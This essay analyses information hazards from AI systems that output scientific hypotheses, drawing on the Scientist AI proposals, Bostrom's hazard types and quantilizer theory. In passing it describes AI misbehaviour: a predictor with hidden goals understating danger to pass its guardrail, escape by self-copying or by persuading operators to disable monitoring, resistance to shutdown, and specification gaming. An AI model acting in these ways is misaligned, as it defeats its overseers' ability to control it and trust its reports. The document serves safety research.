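# Information hazards when an AI system outputs scientific hypotheses rather than actions

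## What a theory sampler is and what an information hazard is

An information hazard is a risk that spreading true information will cause harm or enable someone to cause it. People who work on weapons or dangerous diseases have long considered such risks. These risks now matter for AI safety too, because some researchers hope to make advanced AI safe by building systems that explain and predict but pursue no goals. One such design is the Scientist AI, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues proposed in 2025. Such a system generates hypotheses, weighs them against the data and reports the result. Much of the case for its safety rests on its honesty, which does not prevent its true answers from causing harm.

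Suppose that a public health agency gives such a system the records of an outbreak and asks why patients in one region fall more seriously ill than patients elsewhere. The system considers many explanations and ranks a particular mechanism in the pathogen highest. The explanation is correct, so doctors can use it to choose treatments, and officials can look for the same mechanism in other regions. But anyone who reads it could also learn how to make a milder strain worse. The agency had good reason to ask, and the system answered truthfully, so any harm would come from what someone does after reading the answer.

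### How a theory sampler weighs hypotheses

A hypothesis, or theory, is a statement or set of statements that someone offers to explain data. Bayesian statistics gives each hypothesis a probability before the data come in, the prior, and another probability afterwards, the posterior. The link between them is the likelihood: how probable the data would be if the hypothesis were true. For a hypothesis T and data D, Bayes' rule reads

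P(T | D) = P(T) × P(D | T) / (the sum of the same product over all rival hypotheses).

The prior can favor simple explanations. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) uses a prior that halves with each extra bit needed to write a theory down. A theory ten bits longer than another therefore has a prior 1,024 times smaller, and it can still end up more probable if it fits the data well enough to make up for that factor.

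In an example with invented numbers, there are three rival explanations for the outbreak. The second takes one bit more to state than the first, and the third takes one bit more than the second, so their priors are in the ratio 4:2:1.

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood | Prior × likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hospitals in the region test only their sickest patients | 0.571 | 0.02 | 0.011 | 0.14 |
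| Patients in the region are older | 0.286 | 0.05 | 0.014 | 0.17 |
| The pathogen there works by a different mechanism | 0.143 | 0.40 | 0.057 | 0.69 |

The third hypothesis goes from least to most probable because the records would be surprising under the other two. A theory sampler draws hypotheses at random, each with a probability equal to its posterior. In a hundred draws from this table, it would produce the mechanism about 69 times, the patients' age about 17 times and selective testing about 14 times.

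Sampling shows how unsure the system should be through the spread of the draws, which naming only the most probable hypothesis would not. The sampled hypotheses' predictions can also be averaged. For example, the agency might ask whether severe cases will remain unusually common once hospitals test everyone. If the chance is 10, 60 and 90 per cent under the three hypotheses, the average weighted by their posterior probabilities is about 74 per cent. Bengio and colleagues see a safety benefit in this averaging, because ordinary training can put all of a model's confidence in one of several equally good explanations, and a neglected one may predict a disaster.

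No one can calculate the exact posterior over every theory that a language can express, because the sum in Bayes' rule would run over all of them. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to draw theories with approximately their posterior probabilities, using methods such as generative flow networks (GFlowNets). A GFlowNet learns to produce objects with a frequency proportional to a score. Here the score is prior times likelihood, which needs no sum over rival theories. Training can miss regions that contain good theories, and those theories then get too little probability. As of early 2025, researchers had tried these methods only on fairly short theories within single domains.

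Bayes' rule does not account for what a reader might do with a hypothesis. The prior measures simplicity and the likelihood measures fit, so a dangerous mechanism ranks as high as a harmless one that is equally simple and fits the data equally well. A sampler can also output unlikely hypotheses, so a theory with a posterior of 5 per cent has about a 64 per cent chance of appearing at least once in twenty independent draws.

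### The parts of the Scientist AI

The Scientist AI of February 2025 has two main parts. The world model takes in observations and generates theories about causes and effects, weighted by their posterior probabilities. It writes the theories as logical statements in ordinary or formal language, and they can include causes that nobody has observed. The inference machine takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y given X by averaging over the theories, as in the 74 per cent above. It keeps no memory between questions.

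Bengio and colleagues wanted the system to speed up research, check the actions of other AI systems, and help people work out whether and how they could build much more powerful AI safely. In the research cycle they describe, the system samples theories that fit the data, then proposes experiments that would help tell those theories apart. Humans run or simulate the experiments and feed the results back in as new data. Hypotheses are therefore a main product of the system, and people are supposed to read and act on them.

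The claim that such a system is safer than an AI agent depends on dividing agency into three "pillars", each a matter of degree. Affordances are the actions open to a system. Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer one outcome to another when the two are otherwise equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing, whereas a classifier that only learns to fit its data has no such preference. Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI needs all three to pose the dangers of an agent that escapes human control, and that removing any one would therefore remove most of that risk. Their design keeps the intelligence and limits the other two. The system can only return its best estimate of a probability, and its training gives it no preference about what happens in the world.

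This is a reasonable argument about loss of control, but it is much weaker when applied to the outbreak case, where the machine need supply only the intelligence and a reader can bring the goals and the means to act. Bengio and colleagues accept, when they discuss "oracles" (AI systems that only answer questions), that the answers still affect the world because they inform people's decisions.

Two 2026 papers from LawZero rename and rearrange the parts. Bengio launched the organisation in Montreal in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*. In March, *The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) described a "generator" that explores hypotheses and an "estimator" that assigns probabilities. By July, *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) had renamed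 them the Explainer and the Predictor.

The Predictor takes a statement and a context and returns the probability that the statement is true in that context. It is trained to match P_n, the exact Bayesian posterior given a fixed dataset of n records. Bengio and colleagues call this target honest because it depends only on the prior, the data and the class of models, and not on what would happen if someone heard the answer, though an honest probability can still be wrong. The Explainer proposes unobserved statements, such as causes, mechanisms or steps in an argument, that might bear on a question, and the Predictor then estimates their probabilities. The Scaffold is ordinary code around both that decides what to release. Its Guardrail uses a Predictor to estimate the harm of releasing an answer and can replace the answer with "noprediction".

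In the 2025 design, the world model was supposed to generate theories and weight them correctly. The later design splits this work between the Explainer, which supplies candidates, and the Predictor, which supplies the weights, so the theory sampler is now the two working together. Fornasiere and colleagues conclude from this split that the generator need not meet the same safety standard as the estimator, since a misleading argument does little damage if a neutral judge evaluates it afterwards. That works for false or slanted arguments, but it doesn't protect against a correct account of a dangerous mechanism, because a neutral judge of truth would rightly give it a high probability.

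The July paper allows the system to return the Explainer's statements alongside a probability, so that people can inspect the reasoning. In the outbreak case, those statements would contain the mechanism, which is the hazardous part of the answer. Returning them would help an auditor look for hidden motives, but it would also reveal the mechanism to a reader unless the Guardrail covered the explanation as well as the probability.

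All of this is still a design. Fornasiere and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that the work was under way and much remained to be done. The July paper sets requirements for one central step, sorting training data into established facts and records of what people have said, but does not give a finished algorithm.

### Three kinds of information hazard

The standard definition comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose paper *Information Hazards* (2011) defines an information hazard as a risk that comes from the spread, or possible spread, of true information that "may cause harm or enable some agent to cause harm". The word "true" excludes lies and mistakes, which do harm in more familiar ways. Bostrom also excludes commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, because the harm does not come from anything the listeners learn about the world.

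His catalogue has about thirty entries, and three matter most for a system that produces hypotheses. A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the blueprint of a thermonuclear weapon. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, a well-prepared developer may need no more guidance than the idea of using nuclear fission to make a bomb. Even demonstrating that something is possible can help others, because they then know that the effort can succeed.

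An attention hazard can arise from information that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm must search among countless possible methods, and pointing out the few most potent ones shortens that search. Bostrom therefore rejects the common assumption that discussing public information can do no further harm.

A theory is most naturally classed as an idea hazard, because it states in general terms how something works. It is also a data hazard if it spells out the mechanism in enough detail to use. Ranking theories adds an attention hazard. Even if all three explanations of the outbreak had already appeared in print, among dozens of others, a reader who learned that one of them was 69 per cent likely given the evidence would know where to look first.

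The 69 per cent also shows how a hypothesis that may turn out false can still convey true information. The mechanism counts as information in Bostrom's sense only if it is real. But the statement that the evidence favours it can be true even if the mechanism is not real, and a reader who trusts the system can act on that statement.

Even a single number can be hazardous. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives a toy query in which a user describes a procedure, left as X, Y and Z, and asks whether it would yield a deadly toxin. The user already has the idea and the details, and the Predictor would return only a probability. The user could judge from that probability whether the procedure was worth trying, so it is closest to an attention hazard. In the example, the system withholds the probability.

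Bostrom did not try to measure how common or serious such hazards are, or weigh them against the benefits of knowledge. People can use his categories to recognise a hazard, but not to decide whether to suppress it.

### Four ways a predictor can contribute to harm

A system that only predicts can contribute to harm through hidden goals, errors, deliberate misuse or the disclosure of true information. A remedy for one of these may not help with another.

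A predictor with hidden goals would skew its answers to bring about some outcome. It might repeatedly understate the danger of certain releases so that they pass the Guardrail. The formal safety theorem in the July 2026 paper bounds the probability that training produces such a predictor. LawZero said when it presented the paper that the argument does not by itself cover deliberate misuse or one-off honest mistakes.

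The system can be wrong without anyone intending to mislead, either because the data are too thin or because the network approximates the posterior badly. If the first outbreak records came mostly from hospitals with unusual testing rules, the system might rank selective testing as the most likely explanation, and the agency might prepare for a milder disease than the one it faced.

Bengio and colleagues argued in 2025 that a Scientist AI would become both more accurate and safer with more computing power. This is plausible for risks from error, but accuracy alone cannot remove the risk of disclosing dangerous but true information. A stronger system would find more true mechanisms, including dangerous ones, and state them with more justified confidence. The added computing power should also improve the Guardrail's estimates of harm, so it is not obvious which effect would be larger.

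In deliberate misuse, a person uses the system with the intent to do harm. The 2025 paper lists designing bioweapons, improving explosives, and tailoring propaganda to sway elections. A user could also turn the system into an agent by repeatedly asking what an agent with some goal would do next, carrying out the answers, and feeding back the results. Fornasiere and colleagues likewise concede that a system without agency "could still be misused" and call for restricting access to it.

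The last route is disclosure. Disclosure harm is the increase in the probability of a harmful event from stating something instead of withholding it. It overlaps with misuse, as when someone who wants to build a weapon asks how a mechanism works and gets a true answer. Propaganda can be misuse without being an information hazard, because it can persuade people without telling them anything true. In the outbreak case, there is an information hazard but no misuse, since the epidemiologist who asks the question wants to treat patients and finds the hazard without looking for it.

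Bostrom's definition applies regardless of who asked for the information or why. The epidemiologist may publish the finding, and someone who has never used the system may then do harm with it. Identity checks and refusals of suspicious requests can stop some misuse, but they would rightly let the outbreak question through, because the question is harmless and the danger first appears in the answer.

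## Why the quantilizer's limit on harm does not carry over from actions to hypotheses

It is hard to recognise every dangerous answer in advance, so a limit on harm that holds even when nobody knows which outputs are dangerous would be valuable. In 2016, Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), published such a limit for AI systems that choose actions, in a paper on what she called quantilizers. A quantilizer picks at random from the better options instead of always taking the best one. Taylor's limit does not cover a theory sampler, even though the sampler also starts from a fixed distribution and picks at random, because the data can raise the probability of a hypothesis by any factor.

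### How a quantilizer limits harm

Taylor was concerned with AI systems whose goals leave something out. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), which announced her work, gives the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether it causes a crash. A maximizer, which always takes the action with the highest expected score, would crash the market if that paid best. Similar failures have already happened on a small scale. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) describes a program that learned to circle endlessly in a boat-racing game, hitting one boost, because this scored more than finishing the race.

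A quantilizer starts from a base probability distribution over actions. It ranks the actions by expected score and keeps the best-scoring ones that together hold a fraction q of the base probability. Then it draws one of these at random, in proportion to their base probabilities. If q is 0.1, it chooses from the top tenth of the base distribution. If q is 1, it copies the base distribution, and as q shrinks towards zero it comes closer to a maximizer that can choose only actions with nonzero base probability.

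The limit on harm takes two steps to derive. Let B(a) be the probability of action a under the base, and Q(a) its probability under the quantilizer. The actions that the quantilizer keeps have a total base probability of q, so it must divide each by q to make them add up to one:

Q(a) = B(a) / q for the actions it keeps, and Q(a) = 0 for the rest.

In both cases Q(a) is at most B(a) / q, which means that no action becomes more than 1/q times likelier than it was under the base. (If one action straddles the cut-off, it gets only the probability left over, and Carey proves that this is no more than B(a) / q either.)

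Now let c(a) be the cost of action a, meaning any harm that the score leaves out. The cost can be zero but not negative. The expected cost is the sum, over all actions, of probability times cost, so

sum of Q(a) × c(a) ≤ (1/q) × sum of B(a) × c(a).

The quantilizer's expected harm is therefore at most 1/q times that of the base distribution, or 10 times for q = 0.1 and 100 times for q = 0.01.

Suppose the base contains 1,000 equally likely plans, one of which would cause a million dollars of damage while the others cause none. Drawing a plan at random from the base gives an expected loss of $1,000. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 draws at random from the 100 plans with the highest scores. Even if the ruinous plan is among them, it has a 1 per cent chance of being drawn, so the expected loss is $10,000. A maximizer would choose that plan if it scored highest, and lose the full million. *Embedded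 Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, compares quantilizing to picking at random from a large heap of apples that contains a single rotten one.

In this example, nobody had to know which plan was ruinous, because the proof holds for every non-negative cost function, including ones the designers have not thought of. Taylor also showed that no other strategy offers a better guarantee at the same level of risk. If a strategy makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base, that action might carry all the hidden cost. If a strategy can take an action the base never produces, its expected cost has no limit.

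### Why the base has to be safe

Taylor's bound is a multiple of the base distribution's own expected cost, so it offers little protection if the base is dangerous. MIRI suggests weighting actions by how likely a human is to perform them. One reason is that people rarely take the bizarre shortcuts a maximizer might find, such as lowering the cancer rate by making another terminal illness more common. People also know from long experience that most ordinary behaviour does not end in disaster.

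Carey assumes that a teacher who forgets to include a requirement in the score will still respect it when demonstrating the task. If the demonstrators' average hidden loss is at most k, the quantilizer's is at most k/q.

Carey also tried the method on three simulated tasks: a car stuck between two hills (901 human demonstrations), a hopping robot (3,835) and video pinball (380). The score in each task was misleading. For example, it rewarded the robot for leaning forward, and an agent that maximized the score leaned until it fell over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizing agents in all three tasks. With q = 0.01 the hopping quantilizer also clearly beat a program that merely copied the human players, but the car and pinball quantilizers did somewhat worse than such programs. The theoretical guarantee applied only to pinball. The quantilizers had only samples from the base and learned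 to imitate the best of them imperfectly, and the theorem does not account for either source of error. These are small tests, but they suggest that much of a quantilizer's good behaviour comes from the base.

*Embedded Agency* asks where a trusted distribution would come from and how anyone would estimate its expected error. It also cautions that designers can keep raising the acceptable risk and see better performance each time, until the system fails, possibly without warning.

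The limit also weakens when a quantilizer chooses repeatedly, as MIRI acknowledges. If a quantilizer with q = 0.1 makes ten separate choices, each action can become at most ten times more likely, but a particular sequence of ten actions can become ten billion times more likely. The tenfold limit therefore fails for any harm that requires the whole sequence.

The bound is also loosest for the most ambitious tasks. Suppose only one in a million plans that a person might propose would cure a certain disease. To pick such a plan reliably, the quantilizer needs a q of about one in a million, and its expected harm may then be a million times that of the base distribution. A scientific discovery usually requires a very small q too, because almost nobody would have proposed the right explanation before seeing the evidence.

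### Putting hypotheses in place of actions

Taylor and Carey prove their results for actions. The new calculation below applies the same reasoning to hypotheses, using Bayes' rule and the definition of a quantilizer. It does not appear in their papers or in the Scientist AI papers.

| | Quantilizer | Theory sampler |
|---|---|---|
| What it draws | An action | A hypothesis |
| Where it starts | The base, such as ordinary human behaviour | The prior, which favours short descriptions |
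| What changes the probabilities | The expected score | The fit to the data |
| Largest possible increase in a probability | 1/q, which the designer chooses | P(D \| h) / P(D), which depends on the data |
| What happens after the draw | The system performs the action | The system may state the hypothesis or keep it internal |

The prior takes the place of the base. Dividing both sides of Bayes' rule by the prior gives the factor by which the data raise or lower the probability of a hypothesis h:

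P(h | D) / P(h) = P(D | h) / P(D).

Here P(D) is the average likelihood of the data over all hypotheses, weighted by their priors. In the outbreak example it is about 0.083. The likelihood under the pathogen mechanism is 0.40, so the data make that hypothesis 4.8 times as likely as it was at the start. This is within the tenfold limit of a quantilizer with q = 0.1, but only because the example has three hypotheses and the least likely starts at 14 per cent, so no data could make any of them more than about seven times as likely.

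In a realistic space of theories, most hypotheses have much lower priors. Suppose a hazardous hypothesis is true, with a prior of one in a million and a posterior of 0.9. Suppose also that the system states whatever it draws, and that stating this hypothesis causes one unit of harm while stating any other causes none. The expected harm of a draw is 0.000001 under the prior and 0.9 under the posterior, which is 900,000 times as much. A quantilizer with q = 0.1 and the same starting distribution could not exceed an expected harm of 0.00001.

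A very improbable hypothesis can become probable with little evidence. An observation that is twice as likely under the hypothesis as under its rivals doubles the odds in its favour, so twenty-three independent observations of this kind raise its probability from one in a million to just under 0.9. Priors this low are not unusual. If the prior halves with each extra bit in a theory's description, a theory 20 bits longer than a rival starts out about a million times less probable. A difference of 100 bits, still very small for scientific theories, lowers the prior by a factor of about 10^30.

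If a designer capped each hypothesis's posterior at ten times its prior, a hypothesis that started at one in a million could never pass one in 100,000, however strong the evidence. The cap would hold back a new treatment as much as a dangerous mechanism, and the system could not learn anything surprising. The designer could instead leave the posterior alone and cap only how often the system draws each hypothesis. The system would then give the mechanism a probability of 0.9 but almost never mention it. That would keep the harm low, but the draws would no longer reflect the evidence and would mislead the epidemiologist who asked about the outbreak.

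A serious objection to the 900,000-fold figure is that, before any data arrive, the average of a hypothesis's posterior over all possible data sets, weighted by their probability, equals its prior. Data that greatly raise the hypothesis's probability must be correspondingly rare. The average ratio of posterior to prior is therefore exactly one, which is lower than the bound for any quantilizer with q below 1.

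The average chance of stating a hypothesis is correct, but it includes cases where the hypothesis is false, and stating a false hypothesis is not an information hazard. Suppose there are a million rival hypotheses, all equally likely, and exactly one is true and dangerous to reveal, whichever it is. With no data, the system has a one-in-a-million chance of naming the true hypothesis. With decisive data, it always names the true one. In both cases, the chance of naming any particular hypothesis, averaged over which one is true, is one in a million, but the decisive data make the system a million times as likely to disclose a dangerous truth.

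Hypotheses drawn from the prior are safe mainly because nearly all of them are false. Ordinary human behaviour is a safer base because people have tried it and seen the results. A quantilizer keeps some of that safety by staying close to human behaviour, but a theory sampler that works well moves away from the prior and towards the truth, and so loses most of the prior's safety.

### What a preference for short theories does

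The Scientist AI's prior is designed to ignore how dangerous a hypothesis is. In their July 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues ask for a prior that is "broad and epistemically neutral", and the honesty of the target depends on this neutrality. Changing the prior to exclude hazards would therefore sacrifice honesty as well as knowledge.

A prior that does not depend on danger could still favour dangerous ideas by accident if they share a property it favours. The 2025 design favours compact theories, and Bengio and colleagues expect this to produce concise causal explanations, in mathematics or ordinary language, that people can follow. They present this as a safety benefit because people can then check the system's reasoning. But a short, clear explanation is also easier to remember and pass on, including to someone who means harm.

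Limited computing power can have the same effect. Bengio and colleagues point out that the equations of quantum physics describe large molecules in principle but take far too much computation to apply. A system with limited computing power will often give more weight to an approximate theory from chemistry, because it can derive predictions from that theory. A reader's computing power is limited too, so the theories that suit the system may also be the easiest for the reader to use.

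This is only a tendency, because a compact theory may leave out practical details that someone would need and that a longer one may include. No one has measured whether short theories are more hazardous overall. We can conclude only that there is no reason to expect a simplicity prior to make hazardous outputs rare in the way that a base distribution of human behaviour makes reckless actions rare.

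The prior does help against a different danger that Bengio and colleagues consider, in which a theory explains the data but also contains hidden instructions for pursuing some goal. The instructions lower the theory's prior probability by making it longer, without improving its fit to the data, and they may even worsen the fit. A true hazardous mechanism can also make a theory longer, but it can improve the fit enough to outweigh the extra length, as it did in the outbreak example.

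### Why a low probability offers little protection

Many hazardous hypotheses will rank low because they are among the less likely explanations of whatever someone asked about. Researchers may still come across these hypotheses, because they will draw from a theory sampler many times to obtain a range of explanations.

If a hypothesis has a weight of 0.001, the chance that it appears at least once in n independent draws is 1 − 0.999^n.

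| Number of draws | Chance that the hypothesis appears at least once |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
| 5,000 | 99.3% |

A quantilizer also becomes riskier when it makes many choices. If an action has a base probability of one in a million and q is 0.1, the quantilizer has at most a one-in-100,000 chance of taking it on each choice, and at most about a 1 per cent chance of taking it at least once in 1,000 choices. The designer can calculate the per-choice limit in advance from the base probability and q. The designer has no such figure for a theory sampler, because the weight of each hypothesis depends on data that the designer may not have seen.

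A hypothesis can also do most of its harm the first time someone reads it. Stopping a harmful action after it first occurs prevents repetitions, but nobody can make a reader forget an idea. The chance that a harmful hypothesis appears at least once is therefore often a better measure of the danger than the average number of times it appears.

A reader also does not need to be convinced that a hypothesis is true before acting on it. A drug company will test a compound that will probably fail, because one success can pay for many failures. Someone who wants to cause harm can reason in the same way and act on a hypothesis with a 30 per cent chance of being right. If that person had several independent leads of the same quality, finding one that worked would take a little over three attempts on average. False leads waste time and money, which gives some protection when tests are expensive but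 much less when they are cheap.

Suppose the system released only hypotheses with a posterior below one half, on the assumption that uncertain ideas are harmless. It would release the 30 per cent hypothesis and withhold well-supported harmless findings, which are the most useful part of its output.

### Why better accuracy can increase the harm

Suppose the dangerous mechanism in the outbreak is real, and further records raise its posterior from 0.3 to 0.9. With this improvement in accuracy, the chance that a single draw gives the agency a false explanation falls from 0.7 to 0.1, but the draw becomes three times as likely to cause a different kind of harm by revealing the mechanism.

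If the mechanism is not real, more data will tend to lower its weight, and fewer people will pursue it. Greater accuracy increases the harm from disclosure only when the hazard is real. This offers little reassurance in a field such as infectious disease, where some true mechanisms are certainly dangerous.

A quantilizer never makes an action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the base distribution. Better estimates of the actions' scores may change which actions it keeps, but the limit is the same for a crude system and a very capable one. A theory sampler's output has no such fixed limit, so as the sampler becomes more accurate, the chance that it draws a true hazardous hypothesis can keep rising towards certainty.

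### Drawing a hypothesis and stating it

The discussion so far assumes that the sampler outputs every hypothesis it draws, but it doesn't have to. A quantilizer carries out the action it selects, whereas a theory sampler can draw a thousand hypotheses, average their predictions and release only the final probability. As long as nobody outside the system sees the hypotheses, they can do harm only through what that probability reveals.

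In their July 2026 design, Bengio and colleagues separate the trained Predictor from the predictions that the system releases, and use a different symbol for each. They say they do not intend to release the Predictor's output directly, since this could lead to misuse. Updating on data changes only the posterior, but releasing a prediction can change future events, so they model the release mathematically as an intervention, meaning an action.

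If stating a hypothesis is an action, one could apply Taylor's method to the statements. The base distribution could be the kinds of claims that scientists already publish, and the system would choose at random from the best-supported tenth of them. Its expected disclosure harm would then be at most ten times that of ordinary scientific publishing, which already carries some risk. However, the system would still be very unlikely to output a finding that no scientist was likely to publish, and it could never output one that scientists would never have published. Such a system could help sort existing ideas, but people want a theory sampler mainly for new ones.

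Without a safe base, the harm has to be counted one hypothesis at a time. The following formula, like the comparison above, is a new derivation. For a single draw,

expected disclosure harm = sum over all hypotheses h of w(h) × r(h) × e(h).

The weight w(h) is the posterior probability P(h | D), which is also the chance that the system draws h. The release chance r(h) is the probability that the system states h after drawing it. The effect on readers, e(h), is the probability of the harmful event if the system states h, minus its probability if the system withholds h.

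In the outbreak example, the mechanism has a weight of 0.69. Suppose that stating it would raise the probability of a deliberate release by one in a thousand, and that stating either of the other two explanations would make no difference. If the system states everything it draws, the expected disclosure harm is 0.69 × 0.001 = 0.00069, or about one in 1,450. If a check keeps the system from stating the mechanism 95% of the time, the harm falls to about one in 29,000. The check doesn't change the posterior, so the system can represent the evidence internally just as faithfully.

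The system states h on any one draw with probability w(h) × r(h), the weight of h multiplied by the chance that the check lets it through. Without a check, a hypothesis with a weight of 0.001 has a 63 per cent chance of being stated at least once in 1,000 draws. A check that stops it 95 per cent of the time reduces that chance to about 5 per cent, provided that the check fails independently on each draw. If the check fails because it misclassifies the hypothesis as safe, it may fail on every draw, and the chance would then be 63 per cent again.

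The effect on readers is the hardest term to estimate. It can be negative, since officials may use a finding to prevent the event that the designers fear. It depends on who reads the answer, what they already know, what they can do and how the system presents the hypothesis. A reader who sees a probability of 0.9 beside a mechanism has more reason to act than one who sees 0.3, so a higher posterior can raise the harm both by making the system more likely to state the hypothesis and by making the statement more persuasive.

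Designers cannot lower w(h) without misrepresenting the evidence. They can influence e(h) to some extent by restricting who sees the answers. They control r(h) most directly, but to set it sensibly they need at least a rough estimate of e(h) for each hypothesis. Taylor's bound needed no such estimate, because it holds however harmful the individual actions are.

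## What the formal safety argument for the Scientist AI covers and leaves out

To decide which hypotheses a system may state, designers need to know how much harm each one would do. The formal safety argument that Bengio and colleagues published in July 2026 mainly addresses a different problem, by limiting the chance that training produces a Predictor with a hidden tendency to bring about a catastrophe. Such a Predictor would have to misjudge harm repeatedly and in a coordinated way, but a true answer can enable a catastrophe without any such misjudgement. For true answers, the argument relies on a condition that Bengio and colleagues state but do not prove.

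### Training without a stake in the outcome

Bengio and colleagues want to prevent what they call implicit agency, which is goal-directed behaviour that no designer specified. They think language models can acquire it by imitating people, who have goals, and through training that rewards answers for pleasing human raters. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), the statement that accompanied the paper, gives flattery as a mild result and resistance to shutdown as a serious one.

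The design separates what people have claimed from what is true, to discourage imitation. *AI Safety* (2026), a paper on how to assure the safety of whole AI systems, gives the example of a company that says on a certain date that its product is safe. The training record shows only that the company said so, and the Predictor has to work out from all the evidence whether the product is safe.

Bengio and colleagues require consequence-invariant training to keep rewards from shaping the Predictor's answers. No part of the training process may reward, penalise, rank or select a Predictor because of the actual, predicted or desired effects of releasing its answers. This covers both the training objective and the choice between saved versions of the network. The Predictor learns from a fixed dataset. If its answers later affect the world, records of those effects can enter only a later dataset,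 as ordinary observations.

The Predictor may still forecast consequences, including those of its own answers. In the outbreak example, training would penalise a poor estimate of how many patients will fall ill, but would not favour an estimate for alarming officials into keeping cases down.

The formal definition uses reshufflings of the future. A permitted reshuffling σ leaves the past alone and preserves all prior probabilities, as swapping heads and tails in every future toss of a fair coin would. A Predictor Q is consequence-invariant if it gives the same probability to a statement y in a context x as to their reshuffled counterparts:

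Q(y | x) = Q(σy | σx).

Bengio and colleagues illustrate this with a number that moves up or down one step at a time, partly in response to the Predictor's published forecasts. To steer the number to ten, a Predictor would have to push it up from below ten and down from above. The symmetry rules this out, because any push at one position requires an equal and opposite push at its mirror image across zero. The symmetry does not rule out steering towards zero, which is its own mirror image.

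Bengio and colleagues prove that the honest target has this symmetry. They require it of the training process but not of every Predictor produced during training, since a partly trained one makes asymmetric errors. They admit that the symmetry is hard to test from a system's behaviour alone.

This neutrality also means that the Predictor cannot learn to withhold dangerous truths. If it assigned the outbreak mechanism a lower probability because publishing the mechanism would be dangerous, its answer would depend on the answer's effects, which the training is meant to prevent. Training gives the Predictor no incentive to either spread or withhold such truths, so the Guardrail has to do any withholding.

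### What counts as a dangerous Predictor

The designers first specify a harmful event H. They then compare two ways of running the system. In one, it releases the Predictor's answers whenever the Guardrail lets them through, and in the other it responds to every question with "noprediction". The extra risk from the Predictor is

a_H(Q) = logit P_n(H | guarded answers from Q) − logit P_n(H | no answers at all),

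or zero if the difference is negative. The logit of a probability p is the logarithm of its odds, p / (1 − p). A Predictor is dangerous if its extra risk exceeds the system threshold A_safe.

Suppose H is the deliberate release of a pathogen, and its probability is one in a thousand if the system gives no answers and two in a thousand if it does. Answering raises the log-odds of H by about 0.69, so the Predictor counts as dangerous if the designers have set A_safe at 0.5, but acceptable if they have set it at 1.

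Under this definition, a Predictor is equally dangerous whether it leads to the harmful outcome H through true answers or false ones, and whether or not it has hidden goals. The definition therefore covers disclosure harm if the designers choose a suitable H. If H were an AI system's escape from human control, someone's use of a true answer to cause an epidemic would not count. Bengio and colleagues leave the choice of H to people and describe it as a very difficult normative question, which they do not resolve.

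The definition also measures risk by the honest target's estimates, because no one knows the true probabilities. If nothing in the data indicates that a mechanism is hazardous, a Predictor can contribute to a disaster without counting as dangerous under the definition.

### The theorem and its two factors

Training starts from a randomly initialised network and adjusts it to reduce a loss, a number that measures how far its answers are from those of the honest target. Only the honest target has a loss of zero. Bengio and colleagues sort all possible Predictors into narrow bands according to their loss, so that those in one band are about equally inaccurate overall. Their theorem is

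probability that training has produced a dangerous Predictor ≤ C_bad × R_shell.

R_shell is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band, among those that random initialisation could produce before training. C_bad is a limit on how much training can multiply the dangerous fraction within a band. If at most one Predictor in a billion is dangerous in any band before training, and training can multiply that fraction by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous Predictor is at most one in a million. The limit applies at every step of training, so it also covers runs stopped early.

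In the proof, the probability of a dangerous Predictor is a sum over all bands. Each term is the chance that training is in that band times the fraction of the band that is dangerous. Each fraction is at most C_bad × R_shell and the chances add up to one, so the probability of a dangerous Predictor is also at most C_bad × R_shell.

The limit is useful only if both factors are small, and Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that no one can compute either directly in practice. They suggest searching for dangerous Predictors in the bands that training reaches. Finding many would refute the claim that R_shell is small, but a fruitless search would not confirm it.

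### Why dangerous Predictors might be rare

Bengio and colleagues argue informally that both factors are small, in three parts: S1, S2 and S3. S1 limits the argument to harms that are hard to bring about. A single mistaken prediction is unlikely to cause such a harm. To cause one, the Predictor must depart from the honest target many times or by very large amounts. In particular, it must repeatedly give the Guardrail predictions that harmful steps are safe.

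None of the safety argument's examples of harmful events involves a reader who learns a dangerous fact. In one, an AI system escapes human oversight by copying itself to an outside server or persuading its operators to switch off monitoring. In another, the system itself or a third party gains concentrated control of economic, computational or political resources. The most detailed example is a mental-health chatbot that gradually does severe harm to many users who were healthy at first, while a Predictor acting as its Guardrail approves each reply.

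Under S2, few Predictors make the particular errors needed for such a harm, even among those with the same loss. In the chatbot example, suppose the harm occurs only if the Guardrail wrongly approves 100 critical replies to each of 100 users. If 1 per cent of Predictors make any given one of these 10,000 errors, and the errors are independent, the fraction that make all of them is 0.01^10,000 = 10^−20,000. Bengio and colleagues offer this figure only to give a sense of scale, and the theorem does not assume independence.

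An appendix makes a similar point with geometry. It represents a Predictor's errors as an arrow in a space with one dimension for each question. If 10,000 of a million dimensions matter for the harm, an arrow pointing in a random direction has on average 1 per cent of its squared length in those dimensions. By the appendix's formula, the chance that it has at least 2 per cent there is below one in 10^800. Real errors do not point in a random direction, however, and Bengio and colleagues warn that the estimate can fail badly if the loss hardly penalises the harmful errors.

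S3 concerns C_bad. Because training receives no signal about consequences, it can favour dangerous Predictors only by accident, for instance if they share some feature that speeds up learning. Bengio and colleagues expect this effect to be small compared with the rarity of the harmful pattern. This is plausible for an elaborate deception, since it is hard to see how training would find one without a signal pointing towards it.

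### Testing the argument on a true hazard

Now suppose that the outbreak mechanism is real and that H is a deliberate release it makes possible. The Predictor gives the mechanism a probability of 0.69, the same as the honest target. This answer contains no error, so the argument that harmful patterns of error are rare does not apply to it. Whether the system discloses the mechanism depends on a separate prediction, the Guardrail's estimate of what will happen if someone reads it.

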